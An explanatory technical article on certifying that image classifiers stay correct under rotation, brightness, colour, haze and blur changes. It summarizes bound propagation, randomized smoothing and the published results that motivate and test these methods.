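# Certified robustness to rotation, brightness, blur and other parametric image changes

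## What a certificate over transformation parameters guarantees

Certified robustness to parametric image changes is a branch of neural network verification, which tries to prove properties of trained networks rather than test them on samples. It covers changes that a few numbers describe completely, such as the angle of a rotation, the size of a brightness shift, the width of a blur or the position of the camera. A certificate guarantees that a network's output stays correct, or within stated limits, for every input in a defined set. Here the set contains every image produced from one photograph by varying those numbers over a chosen range. For example, it might contain all rotations of one stop sign between -5 and 5 degrees, including angles that nobody has tested.

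Two families of methods produce these certificates. Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds layer by layer, from the input set to the network's output. Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a majority vote over randomly perturbed copies of the image, and the size of the majority yields a guarantee that holds with high confidence. Researchers designed both for ℓp balls of images and later had to adapt them to parametric transformations.

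### Attacks by rotation, and a first way to rule them out

Much of the interest in rotations came from attacks. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested standard classifiers of the time against an attacker who could rotate each test image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to roughly a tenth of its width. On CIFAR-10, which has 32x32 colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 92.62% on unchanged images and 60.93% under a randomly chosen rotation and shift. It fell to 2.80% when the attacker tried a grid of 775 combinations on each image and kept the worst. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the corresponding accuracies were 75.96%, 63.39% and 31.42%.

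Following the gradient of the network's error, the usual way to attack pixels, worked poorly when applied to angle and shift. Two hundred steps left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 62.69%, while ten random tries per image lowered it to 20.13%. Engstrom and colleagues attributed this to the error having many low peaks, and found that the angles that fool a network are scattered across separate parts of the range. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no angle fools the network.

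Correct answers at every angle on a grid do not prove that the answers between those angles are correct, even when the grid is very fine. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a million angles spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees. Neighbouring angles differ by only 0.00009 degrees, but the angles between them remain unverified.

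A finite list is enough in one case. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that some image software rounds each moved pixel to the nearest whole position. As the angle grows, a pixel moves along a circle around the image centre, and its rounded position changes only when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns. The paper's tool, VeriVis, collects the crossing angles of all pixels. The rotated image does not change between consecutive crossings, so one test per gap covers the whole range. For a 299x299 image and rotations between -2 and 2 degrees, the list has at most 95,496 angles. For brightness, it has only the 511 whole-number shifts from -255 to 255.

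Because VeriVis only runs the network on images, it also worked on commercial vision services whose internals Pei and colleagues could not inspect. Across twelve kinds of change and fifteen systems, it verified 31.7% of the test images on average. The computation required grows with the square of the number of pixels for rotation and with the cube for shearing. The argument also depends on the rounding, but much image software instead takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels (bilinear interpolation), so a pixel's value varies continuously with the angle. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* that exhaustive evaluation is impossible on continuous ranges, and a proof has to cover infinitely many images at once.

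### The claim to be proved

A classifier f takes an image x and returns one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. An image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers for a 32×32 colour image.

Write T(x, κ) for the image that results from transforming x with parameters κ, and B for the parameter range, the interval or box of values that κ may take. The transformation set consists of the images T(x, κ) for all κ in B. Write m for the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The claim is then

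m(T(x, κ)) > 0 for every κ in B.

Equivalently, the smallest margin over the range is positive. For a network that outputs a number instead of a class, the certificate limits how much that number can change. Pei and colleagues used this form for self-driving models, whose steering angle had to stay within a tolerance t of its value on the unchanged image.

Mohapatra and colleagues, among others, measure the margin from the class that the network predicts on the unchanged image. Such a certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays constant, so it can hold even when the prediction is wrong. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified over the stated range. If a network labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and a verifier certifies 7,000 of those 9,000, certified accuracy is 70%.

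Each certificate covers a single starting image, so certified accuracy describes a test set and guarantees nothing about a new photograph. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst-case parameters, and any attack gives an upper bound. The CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked misclassifies all but 2.80% of the test images at some angle and shift, so no method that avoids false certificates could have certified more than 2.80% of the images for that network.

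### Why ℓp balls fit badly

Most verification research has used a different set, the ℓp ball, which contains all images within a fixed distance of the original, measured over pixel values with an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Mohapatra and colleagues note that a ball is also a transformation set, with a separate parameter for every pixel value. A ball around a CIFAR-10 image therefore has 3,072 parameters, compared with one for a rotation.

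A uniform brightness shift of 0.1 hardly troubles a human viewer, but it moves all 3,072 values of a 32x32 colour image by 0.1, so its ℓ2 length is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. An ℓ2 ball wide enough to hold the brightened image also holds every image in which ten pixels have flipped from black to white, or in which a patch of 10 by 10 pixels has changed by 0.3 in all three colours, which is enough to paint over a small object. At 224x224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, the same shift has a length of about 39. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that smaller changes can replace the object in an image. A change of length 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, and one of length 22 replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry.

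In the ℓ∞ norm the shift measures only 0.1 at any resolution, but a ball of that radius also includes images in which each value rises or falls independently of its neighbours. Training against such changes did not carry over to geometric ones in experiments by Engstrom and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 6.02% accuracy under the grid of rotations and translations. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the standard network kept 26.02% and the ℓ∞-trained one 1.20%.

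A certificate for the whole ball would also cover the brightness shift, since the brightened images lie inside the ball, but it is far harder to get and, for large balls, not desirable. Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ℓ∞ distance 0.4 and constructed images within that distance that people read as a different digit. On the images they made by hand, the network agreed with the human labels in 12% of cases. The proofs were correct, and the network's answer stayed constant as guaranteed, but it should have changed for these images.

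Transformation sets avoid most of this trouble because their ranges have a visible meaning, but whoever sets a rotation range still has to stop well short of 180 degrees, which turns a 6 into a 9. Mohapatra and colleagues reported in 2019 that the same verifiers certified ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger when they worked with the parameters than when the change was converted into an ℓp distance. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses camera parameters partly because ℓp balls give bounds too loose to prove anything useful.

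### Bound propagation

The simplest version of bound propagation uses intervals. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest possible values of each pixel and uses them to compute the same bounds for every neuron in the first layer, then in the second, and so on up to the margin. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the claim holds.

Interval arithmetic takes little computation, but it ignores how pixel values vary together. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.6 and 0.5, the same brightness shift between -0.1 and 0.1 applies to both, and a neuron computes the first minus the second. The shift cancels, so the true result is always 0.1. Interval arithmetic uses only the pixels' separate ranges, 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.6, and returns a range from -0.1 to 0.3. A proof that needs this neuron to be positive therefore fails, even though the neuron is always positive.

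Linear bounds fix this because the verifier carries expressions such as 0.6 + b and 0.5 + b instead of plain numbers, so the subtraction gives exactly 0.1. The nonlinear parts of the network still introduce error. Linear relaxation replaces each nonlinear function with straight lines that bound it from below and above. For example, the most common activation function, ReLU, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z lies between -1 and 3, the line 0.75 × (z + 1) bounds ReLU from above, and either the line z or the constant 0 bounds it from below. At z = 0, the upper line gives 0.75, while the true value is 0. Every such neuron adds a gap like this, and the gaps accumulate from layer to layer.

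A verifier must also choose how to enclose the pixel curve before the first layer. This curve gives the value of one pixel in the transformed image as a function of the transformation parameters, and for a rotation it can bend sharply. Early methods bounded it with an interval, Balunović and colleagues later enclosed it between sloping lines, and Batten and colleagues use several line segments on each side.

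When the lower bound on the margin is negative, the claim is undecided, because either some parameter value breaks the classification or the bounds are too loose. The standard remedy is branch and bound, which splits a range into parts and bounds each part until the claim is proved or refuted. The curves are straighter within a smaller part, so the lines fit them more closely. A verifier can split the parameter range itself, or it can split on a neuron by treating z below 0 and z above 0 as separate cases, since ReLU is exactly a straight line in each. Having few parameters helps keep the number of pieces manageable. Ten rounds of halving turn one range of angles into 1,024 pieces, whereas halving each of 3,072 pixel ranges just once gives 2 to the power of 3,072 pieces.

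A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, though it may fail to certify a true one. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns yes or no. Interval and linear bounds alone are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound can make them complete for ReLU networks. But completeness applies to the set the verifier receives. If that set is an enclosure of the pixel curves rather than the true transformation set, even a complete verifier may return a counterexample that no rotation of the photograph produces.

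Complete verification has required a lot of computation. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, complete verifiers and the tighter incomplete ones could then handle only networks of the size used for CIFAR-10. The tools have since improved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that first place went to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Four of the tools entered a benchmark built on VGG-16, an ImageNet-scale classifier, though entering does not mean they solved it. The scoring reflects how much the field values soundness, with 10 points for a correct answer and a 150-point penalty for an incorrect one.

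A method that is sound on paper can also give a wrong result when run, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds every result. A margin bound of 0.0000001, for example, may be positive only because of rounding. PyRAT's developers state, in a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, that the third-place tool's bounds also account for floating-point error.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds on layers and works with a network of any size or design. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start from a base classifier f and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of the input image. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f outputs most often on the noisy copies.

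The guarantee comes from overlap. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it, and changing x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds share most of their mass, and a class with a large majority in the old cloud cannot lose it in the new one. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far the majority can shrink. Suppose that f returns the top class with probability at least p. Of all classifiers consistent with that, the worst is one whose decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ, and for this classifier the probability of the top class falls to

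Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the change. The value stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). With more than two classes, and with q as an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, the answer of g is constant within the ℓ2 radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The formula gives the largest radius that can be certified from p and q alone. Setting q to 1 − p reduces it to R = σΦ⁻¹(p), so a top-class probability of 0.8 gives a radius of 0.84σ and a probability of 0.99 gives 2.33σ.

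Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on its probability, with an allowed error α of 0.001. The number of copies limits the radius the method can certify. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). For 1,000 copies at 99.9% confidence, this bound is 0.9931, which caps the radius at about 2.46σ even if the network would classify every possible noisy copy correctly. With 100,000 copies, the cap rises only to about 3.8σ.

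With a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. Certification took 110 seconds per image on 2019 hardware. Lecuyer and colleagues had already certified an ImageNet classifier by smoothing, but their looser formula gave smaller radii. A brightness shift of 0.1 has a length of about 39 at that resolution, far beyond even the larger radii. Later methods such as TSS (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) therefore draw random transformation parameters instead of pixel noise. Engstrom and colleagues had already let a CIFAR-10 network vote over randomly rotated and shifted copies of an image, which raised its accuracy under the grid attack from 71.15% to 81.52%, but they had no proof of robustness.

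A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the base network f. Anyone relying on the certificate therefore has to deploy g, which runs f on many copies of the image and takes a vote for every prediction. The ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies per image, and on 1% with 10,000 copies, because the vote was too close.

### Worst case, sampling error and average case

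Guarantees in this literature differ considerably in strength. A sound bound-propagation method gives a deterministic, worst-case guarantee that the margin is positive at every parameter value in the range.

Randomized smoothing also addresses the worst case, but its certificate relies on an estimate of p that may be wrong. With α at 0.001, each image has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate, so certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would produce at most ten false certificates on average. This chance comes from the noise drawn during certification, not from which angle later occurs. If the estimate is right, no parameter value in the certified range changes the vote, even if an attacker chooses the value.

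Testing the network on randomly drawn parameters gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose 1,000 random angles between -5 and 5 degrees all give the correct class. By the same arithmetic as in the smoothing example, the network is right on at least 99.31% of the range, with 99.9% confidence. It could still be wrong on the other 0.69%, about 0.07 degrees in total, and an attacker needs only one angle where it fails. Accuracy can be much lower in the worst case than on random draws. In the 2017 CIFAR-10 figures, it was 60.93% for random rotations and shifts and 2.80% for the worst ones on the grid.

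The two are easy to confuse because both are called probabilistic. Batten and colleagues use the word for certificates from randomized smoothing, where it refers to sampling error. Kaulen and colleagues use it for an option in the verifier NNV that relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that calibrates its bounds on sampled inputs and so allows exceptions within the input set. Whether exceptions matter depends on where the parameters come from. If a camera mount vibrates and an engineer has measured the distribution of its angles, a failure rate over that distribution may be the number the engineer needs. That rate stops being valid when the distribution changes, and it does not protect against someone who chooses the angle on purpose.

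## Bounding brightness, contrast, colour and blur

Verification tools take a network and a box of inputs. To prove a claim about brightness with such a tool, one can add the transformation in front of the network as extra layers and make its parameters the new input. For a fixed photograph x, the combined network receives κ and passes the image T(x, κ) to f. Its input is one or two numbers instead of thousands of pixel values, and the parameter range B is a small box. The weights and biases of the added layers encode the photograph, so every test image needs its own combined network, but f stays unchanged.

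In 2019, Mohapatra and colleagues used this technique to build a general tool called Semantify-NN. Any verifier for ℓp balls can run on the combined network if it has linear bounds for the functions in the added layers.

### Brightness and contrast

Suppose a brightness shift b between −0.15 and 0.15 applies to two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is the first pixel minus the second. Bounding each pixel separately ignores that the shift is shared, so it allows any score from −0.10 to 0.50 and cannot prove that the score stays positive.

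With a transformation layer, the verifier receives only b. The layer's two neurons output b + 0.6 and b + 0.4, so their difference is exactly 0.2 for every b in the range.

Contrast fits into the same layer. Semantify-NN changes a pixel x to

(1 + c) × x + b,

where c is the contrast change, and then clips the result to the interval from 0 to 1. Because x is a known number, the expression is affine in c and b, meaning a weighted sum of the two plus a constant. The weight on c is the pixel's own value and the weight on b is 1. In the example the score becomes 0.2 × (1 + c), so contrast changes of up to 0.1 in either direction keep it between 0.18 and 0.22.

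Clipping is the only nonlinear step, and two ReLUs reproduce it exactly:

clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

For z = 1.3 this gives 1.3 − 0.3 = 1. As long as no pixel reaches black or white, each ReLU stays on one linear piece and the verifier's bounds are exact. If b runs from 0 to 0.5 instead, the first pixel turns fully white at b = 0.4, and the score then falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The verifier has to bound this bent curve from below with a straight line, 0.2 − 0.2b, whose smallest value, 0.1, happens to be the true minimum. In a photograph, thousands of pixels saturate at different values of b, and the gaps between the curves and their linear bounds add up.

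### Hue, saturation and lightness

Colour changes look less suitable for this treatment, because image software makes them in a different coordinate system. It converts red, green and blue values into hue, saturation and lightness, changes one of these, and converts back. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, saturation is its strength, and lightness runs from black to white.

For a single photograph, most of this conversion consists of constants. Suppose only the hue changes. As it goes once around the wheel, a pixel's red value stays at its maximum for 120 degrees, falls in a straight line over 60 degrees, stays at its minimum for 120 degrees and rises again over the last 60. Green and blue follow the same curve, displaced by 120 degrees each. The curve has four corners, so one hidden layer of ReLUs can draw it. With the hue h measured in units of 60 degrees from 0 to 6, the curve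 for red is

1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5),

which the layer then stretches and shifts by two constants that depend on the pixel's saturation and lightness. Saturation is simpler still, since a colour moves in a straight line away from the grey of the same lightness until clipping stops it. Lightness needs a tent-shaped function, because colours are strongest at medium lightness and vanish at black and white. All of these functions are exact, so the only errors come from the verifier's relaxation of the ReLUs.

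Mohapatra and colleagues compared the layers with two ways of converting a colour change into pixel ranges. The cruder conversion uses one ℓ∞ radius for all pixels, and the finer one gives each pixel its own range. The table gives their 2019 results for a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 2,048 neurons, averaged over 200 random test images. The last column gives the average smallest change at which a grid search caused a misclassification. No certified average can exceed this value.

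| Change | One radius for all pixels | Separate pixel ranges | Transformation layer | Layer with splitting | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (degrees) | 0.19 | 1.7 | 20.8 | 58.4 | 87.4 |
| Saturation (scale 0 to 1) | 0.0017 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness (scale 0 to 1) | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

Mohapatra and colleagues claim an advantage of two to three orders of magnitude, but this is over the cruder conversion. The layer alone certified about 12 times as much hue change and 47 times as much lightness change as separate pixel ranges did. The gain is still large because even exact ranges for each pixel lose the link between pixels, as in the two-pixel example.

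The figures look better than what a user would find, for two reasons. Each certificate rules out a switch to only one randomly chosen wrong class, and a certificate covering all wrong classes could not be larger. The CIFAR-10 networks were also only 60 to 70% accurate.

### Why the range has to be split

Most of the certified hue range in the table depends on splitting. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that this dependence is partly unavoidable. In a single pass, a linear-relaxation verifier derives inequalities that are linear in the pixel values and hold for every image in the transformation set. These inequalities also hold for all weighted averages of those images (the convex hull), so the pass must fail if the network misclassifies any of these averages.

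For brightness without clipping, this adds no extra images, because the average of two brightened copies is another brightened copy. Turning the hue by 180 degrees, however, replaces each colour with its opposite, and the average of the original and the result is a grey picture. A single pass could therefore certify half the colour wheel only if the network also classified the grey picture correctly. The paper illustrates the problem with two rotated threes whose average looks like an eight.

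Explicit splitting runs a separate pass on each part of the parameter range. Running time grows in proportion to the number of parts, but for colour a few were enough to bring the certificates close to the attack results. Implicit splitting computes the range of every neuron on each part, merges those ranges and draws a single set of lines for the whole parameter range. It adds little computation, but it still runs only one pass, so the limit on averages remains. Semantify-NN used it mainly for rotation, where the layer's bounds were far looser than for colour.

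### Haze, and which network is more robust

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, applied the same kind of reasoning to choosing between networks. Their haze model mixes every pixel with a fixed haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε) × x + ε × C.

The density ε runs from 0, which leaves the photograph unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with a uniform colour. The formula is affine in ε. It needs no clipping because a mixture of two valid colours is a valid colour. With white haze, pixel values of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.6 + 0.4ε and 0.4 + 0.6ε. Their difference is 0.2 × (1 − ε), which stays positive until the picture is completely white. Paterson and colleagues assumed that the haze has the same density everywhere.

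They passed the haze equation as a constraint to Marabou, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, instead of adding layers. They proved results only for haze and tested contrast and blur on individual images. Their contrast formula, (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε) with clipping, is nonlinear in ε, but substituting s = 1/(1 − ε) turns the fraction into 0.5 + s × (x − 0.5), which is affine in s. A verifier could therefore have handled contrast the same way it handles haze, with s as the input.

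The first case study used six networks for German speed-limit signs. A convolutional network had the highest ordinary accuracy, at 98.8%, and a second convolutional network had 98.4%. The second did better at haze densities above about 0.7 and under contrast changes. Among the four simpler networks, the most accurate on clean images fell behind the others after even a little haze. One of those four was fairly robust to haze but handled contrast changes poorly. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks did much better than the simpler ones under most conditions, but worse at blur levels above 0.7. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a system with a haze sensor could switch networks as the haze gets thicker.

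These rankings come from tests and are not guaranteed. The proofs, which cover 30 images for each of two of the small sign networks, also allow a comparison with ℓ∞ robustness. For one image, the smallest ℓ∞ change that fooled the network was 0.002 for the first network and 0.006 for the second, so the second was three times as robust by this measure. But the first network tolerated more haze, up to a density of 0.623 compared with 0.525 for the second. For another image, both networks had the same ℓ∞ value, but one tolerated twice as much haze as the other.

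High tolerance is not always a merit, since both convolutional networks seemed almost unaffected by haze on one class of speed sign only because they assigned a picture of plain haze colour to that class.

Proof and testing gave the same critical haze density for all 30 sign images, but gave different results for one CIFAR-10 image, a photograph of a truck. Testing put the first failure at a density of 0.365, where the network classified the truck as a bird. Marabou found a failure at 0.0723, where the network classified it as a car. The classification was still wrong at 0.15 but correct again at 0.18, so no single threshold separated safe from unsafe haze for this image. The test used binary search and discarded all lower densities whenever the network was right at the midpoint, so it missed the earlier failure.

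### Blur as a linear function of its kernel

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours. The small table of weights is the kernel, and the operation is a convolution. If I is the image and K the kernel, the new pixel at position (i, j) is

(I ∗ K)[i, j] = Σ I[i + k, j + l] × K[k, l],

where the sum runs over the kernel's entries. A verifier usually meets convolution with fixed weights and a varying image. Here the image is fixed and the weights vary, and since the formula multiplies the two, it is linear in the weights as well.

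Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use this to build a transformation layer for blur. They write the kernel as K(z) = A × z + B with constant tables A and B, and linearity gives

I ∗ K(z) = (I ∗ A) × z + I ∗ B.

Two ordinary convolutions, computed once per image, therefore supply all the weights and biases of the added layer. A kernel with m parameters needs m + 1 convolutions.

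The strength z runs from 0, where the kernel leaves the image unchanged, to 1, where it applies the full effect. For diagonal motion blur with a 3×3 kernel, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3, the two neighbours on the diagonal have weight z/3 each and all other weights are 0. The weights always sum to 1, which preserves brightness. At z = 0.3, a white dot on a black background drops to 0.8 and those two neighbours rise to 0.1 each. Box blur, which averages a whole square of pixels, and sharpening, which subtracts some of the neighbours from the centre, work the same way.

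Their main experiments used 45 cases on three small MNIST networks and 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images on ResNet18, which has 11.7 million parameters. The verifier split the range of z where necessary and found either a proof or a counterexample for every query on both benchmarks. ResNet18 took roughly one to five minutes per image. For ResNet18 and box blur up to strength 0.2, the verifier certified 46 of the 50 images at every kernel size from 3 to 9. At full strength, the number fell to 32 for size 3 and 10 for size 9. Sharpening reduced the number much less, with 40 images certified at size 9 and full strength.

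Certification results also depended on the direction of motion blur. On the MNIST networks, with blur of size 9 at full strength, the verifier certified 36 of 45 cases at 90 degrees but only 13 at 135 degrees. It found a counterexample in every remaining case, so the difference comes from the networks' robustness, not from loose bounds.

For comparison, Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented a 2022 method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which aims to cover every kernel of a given size with weights between 0 and 1. The method lets each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. It certified no images on any of the four benchmarks, even with 3×3 kernels. Most queries ended in a counterexample, but these counterexamples may not be blurred versions of the photograph.

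### The width of a Gaussian blur

The image at blur strength z is a mixture of the sharp photograph and the fully blurred one, in proportions 1 − z and z. Changing z does not change the width of the blur, whereas a lens that gradually goes out of focus spreads its blur over more pixels.

In a Gaussian blur of width σ, a pixel at distance r from the centre gets a weight proportional to exp(−r²/(2σ²)), and the software divides all weights by their sum, so the final weights are nonlinear in σ. On a row of five pixels, a blur of width 0.5 gives the centre a weight of about 0.787, each neighbour 0.106 and each outer pixel 0.0003. At width 1, the weights are 0.403, 0.244 and 0.054. An equal mixture of the two kernels has weights 0.595, 0.175 and 0.027. The Gaussian with the same centre weight has a width of about 0.67, but its outer weight is 0.007, a quarter of the mixture's. A mixture of two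 Gaussian kernels is therefore not itself a Gaussian kernel, and a certificate for the mixtures does not cover the widths in between.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) already stated that a complete verifier for piecewise-linear networks can handle convolutions of the image exactly if the perturbed images form a union of polytopes (shapes with flat sides). Images under haze or a parameterised kernel meet this condition because they form a straight segment, but Gaussian blurs of varying width do not, because they form a curve.

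One method encloses the curve between straight lines and splits the range of σ until the lines fit closely. Pei and colleagues avoided the problem in 2017 by using filters whose only parameter is a whole-number kernel size. A 32x32 image allows 31 sizes, so running the network on each is enough. Randomized smoothing can use the fact that two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one wider blur.

*veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, instead replaces the blur formula with a small neural network. The manufacturer's blur model has four parameters (two spatial offsets, a blur width that depends on manufacturing, and the intensity of the target), and its operations are too nonlinear for current verifiers, so the engineers trained the network to imitate the model and put it in front of the detector. They describe the imitation error as negligible next to the sensor's noise. However,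 the proof applies to the imitation, and would extend to the manufacturer's model only with a proven bound on the error and an input set widened by that bound.

Motion blur has a similar gap between angles, since mixing the kernels for 0 and 45 degrees does not produce the kernel for 30 degrees. In the 2026 conference paper *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues assign a separate variable to each kernel entry that the blur line can cross. For a 5×5 kernel and angles from 0 to 45 degrees, this takes eleven variables, each between 0 and 1/5. Their tool, VeriDou, can also add independent noise to every pixel.

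With both kinds of change together, it found counterexamples for 65 to 99% of the queries, depending on the network, compared with at most 53% for mixtures of fixed kernels. Both counts include only images that a perceptual measure rated as similar to the original. Enlarging the set of allowed changes can only add counterexamples, so these results do not refute any earlier certificate. Part of the increase may come from kernels that camera shake cannot produce, because the definition does not require the weights to sum to 1 and some kernels change the brightness of the whole image.

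### Where the bounds get loose

A layer for one parameter treats everything else about the pixel as constant. When two parameters change together, their effects may multiply. This does not happen with brightness and contrast, because each acts on a known pixel value, but a joint change of hue and saturation multiplies the curve for hue by the varying saturation. A change of contrast applied to a partly blurred image also contains a product, that of c and z. A verifier has to relax such products, which adds error before the image reaches the original network.

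Splitting also takes more computation as parameters are added, since halving each of two ranges ten times already gives more than a million parts. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included a benchmark with 16 parameters, which describe a bias field, a smooth variation in brightness across the image. The bias field layer came before a CIFAR-10 network with eight convolutional layers, and tools had five minutes per query. Halving each of the 16 ranges once already gives 65,536 boxes, so splitting on neurons becomes more attractive. VeriDou's pixel noise has a variable for every pixel, which brings back most of the difficulty of ℓp balls.

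Depth also weakens the bounds. In the 2019 experiments of Mohapatra and colleagues, a five-layer CIFAR-10 network had a certified hue range of 67 degrees after splitting, or 77% of the range up to the first successful attack. With a sixth layer of the same size, the certified range was 58 degrees, or 67%, although the attack needed almost the same change for both networks. Brückner and Lomuscio's ResNet18 results show that by 2025 splitting could make up for such losses in a much deeper network when the query had a single parameter.

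## Bounding rotation, scaling and translation

Brightness, haze and blur leave the contents of a photograph in place, so the same pixels enter each formula whatever the parameter values. Rotation, scaling, shearing and translation move the contents, so the value at a given position in the new image comes from different original pixels as the parameters change. That value can rise and fall again within a few degrees of rotation. Before analyzing the network, a verifier needs upper and lower bounds on each pixel's value as a function of the parameters.

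### From the photograph to the pixel curve

Image software usually builds a transformed image backwards. For each position in the new image, it computes the corresponding position in the photograph, takes a value there, and then adjusts contrast and brightness. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the three steps as one function,

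p(κ) = α × I(T⁻¹(x, y)) + β,

where T is the spatial transformation, I the interpolation, α the contrast factor and β the brightness shift. With the photograph and the position (x, y) fixed, p depends only on the parameters κ, and this function is the pixel curve.

The first step uses the inverse of the transformation. If positions are measured from the image centre, the pixel at (x, y) gets its value from these places in the photograph:

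| Transformation | Source position |
|---|---|
| Rotation by θ | (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ) |
| Scaling by λ | (x/λ, y/λ) |
| Shearing by m | (x − m × y, y) |
| Translation by (v, w) | (x − v, y − w) |

The source position rarely falls exactly on a pixel. Bilinear interpolation takes the four pixels around it and averages them, with more weight on the closer ones. Let s and t be the horizontal and vertical distances from the lower-left of the four, both between 0 and 1. The interpolated value is

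(1 − s)(1 − t) × a + s(1 − t) × b + (1 − s)t × c + st × d,

where a and b are the lower two pixel values and c and d the upper two. With a = 0.2, b = 0.6, c = 0.4 and d = 1, multiplying out gives 0.2 + 0.4s + 0.2t + 0.2st. At s = 0.5 and t = 0.25 the result is 0.475.

The product st is one reason the curve bends. A horizontal translation changes only s, so the value follows a straight line. A diagonal translation by k changes both s and t, which produces a term in k². Rotation adds the curvature of sine and cosine, and scaling adds that of 1/λ.

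Corners appear where the source position passes from one group of four pixels to the next, because a, b, c and d then take new values. For example, suppose a picture is black except for one white row directly below the centre row. When the picture turns by θ, the source position for the pixel ten places to the right of the centre moves down by 10 sin θ rows. The pixel brightens from black until it is white at 5.7 degrees, where the curve has a sharp peak, then darkens until it is black again at 11.5 degrees.

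Pixels far from the centre have the most corners. In a 28x28 MNIST digit, the source position for a pixel in the middle of the right edge passes through about seven rows as the angle grows from 0 to 30 degrees. In a 224x224 image, it passes through about 56 rows.

### Intervals, lines and segments

A simpler curve is enough to compare the usual enclosures. Suppose a pixel's value is min(2k, 1) for a parameter k between 0 and 1. As k increases, the pixel brightens steadily from black, becomes white at k = 0.5 and stays white.

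An interval records only that the value lies between 0 and 1, so it encloses an area of 1.

Using one sloping line below the curve and one above it gives tighter bounds. The highest line that stays below the curve is k, which joins the curve's two ends. The best lines above the curve pass through its corner at k = 0.5, and k + 0.5 is one of them. The area between the two lines is 0.5.

Two segments on the upper side, 2k and 1, match the curve exactly if the verifier always applies the lower of the two, and the enclosed area falls to 0.25. The remaining area lies between the curve and its lower line. More segments cannot remove it, because verifiers of this type need a convex set, which must contain the average of any two of its points. At k = 0.5, for example, the true value is 1, but the enclosure still allows 0.5, the average of the black pixel at k = 0 and the white one at k = 1.

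Splitting the range at k = 0.5 reduces the enclosed area to 0, because the curve is a straight line on each half. But the verifier then has to run twice.

For one pixel, the sloping lines seem only modestly better than the interval. They help more when pixels are combined, because the lines for all pixels refer to the same k. If two pixels brighten together and a neuron subtracts one from the other, the verifier can cancel the change, as with the brightness layers.

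### Fitting lines to the whole curve

One way to get such lines is to bound each operation in turn: first sine and cosine, then the products, then the interpolation. Each step widens the gap between the lines and the true pixel values. In 2019, Balunović and colleagues built linear bounds this way to compare them with intervals and with lines fitted to the pixel curve as a whole. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, the step-by-step bounds certified 14% of the images, intervals certified none, and the fitted lines certified 90%. For scaling by up to 4%, the figures were 23%, 0% and 75%.

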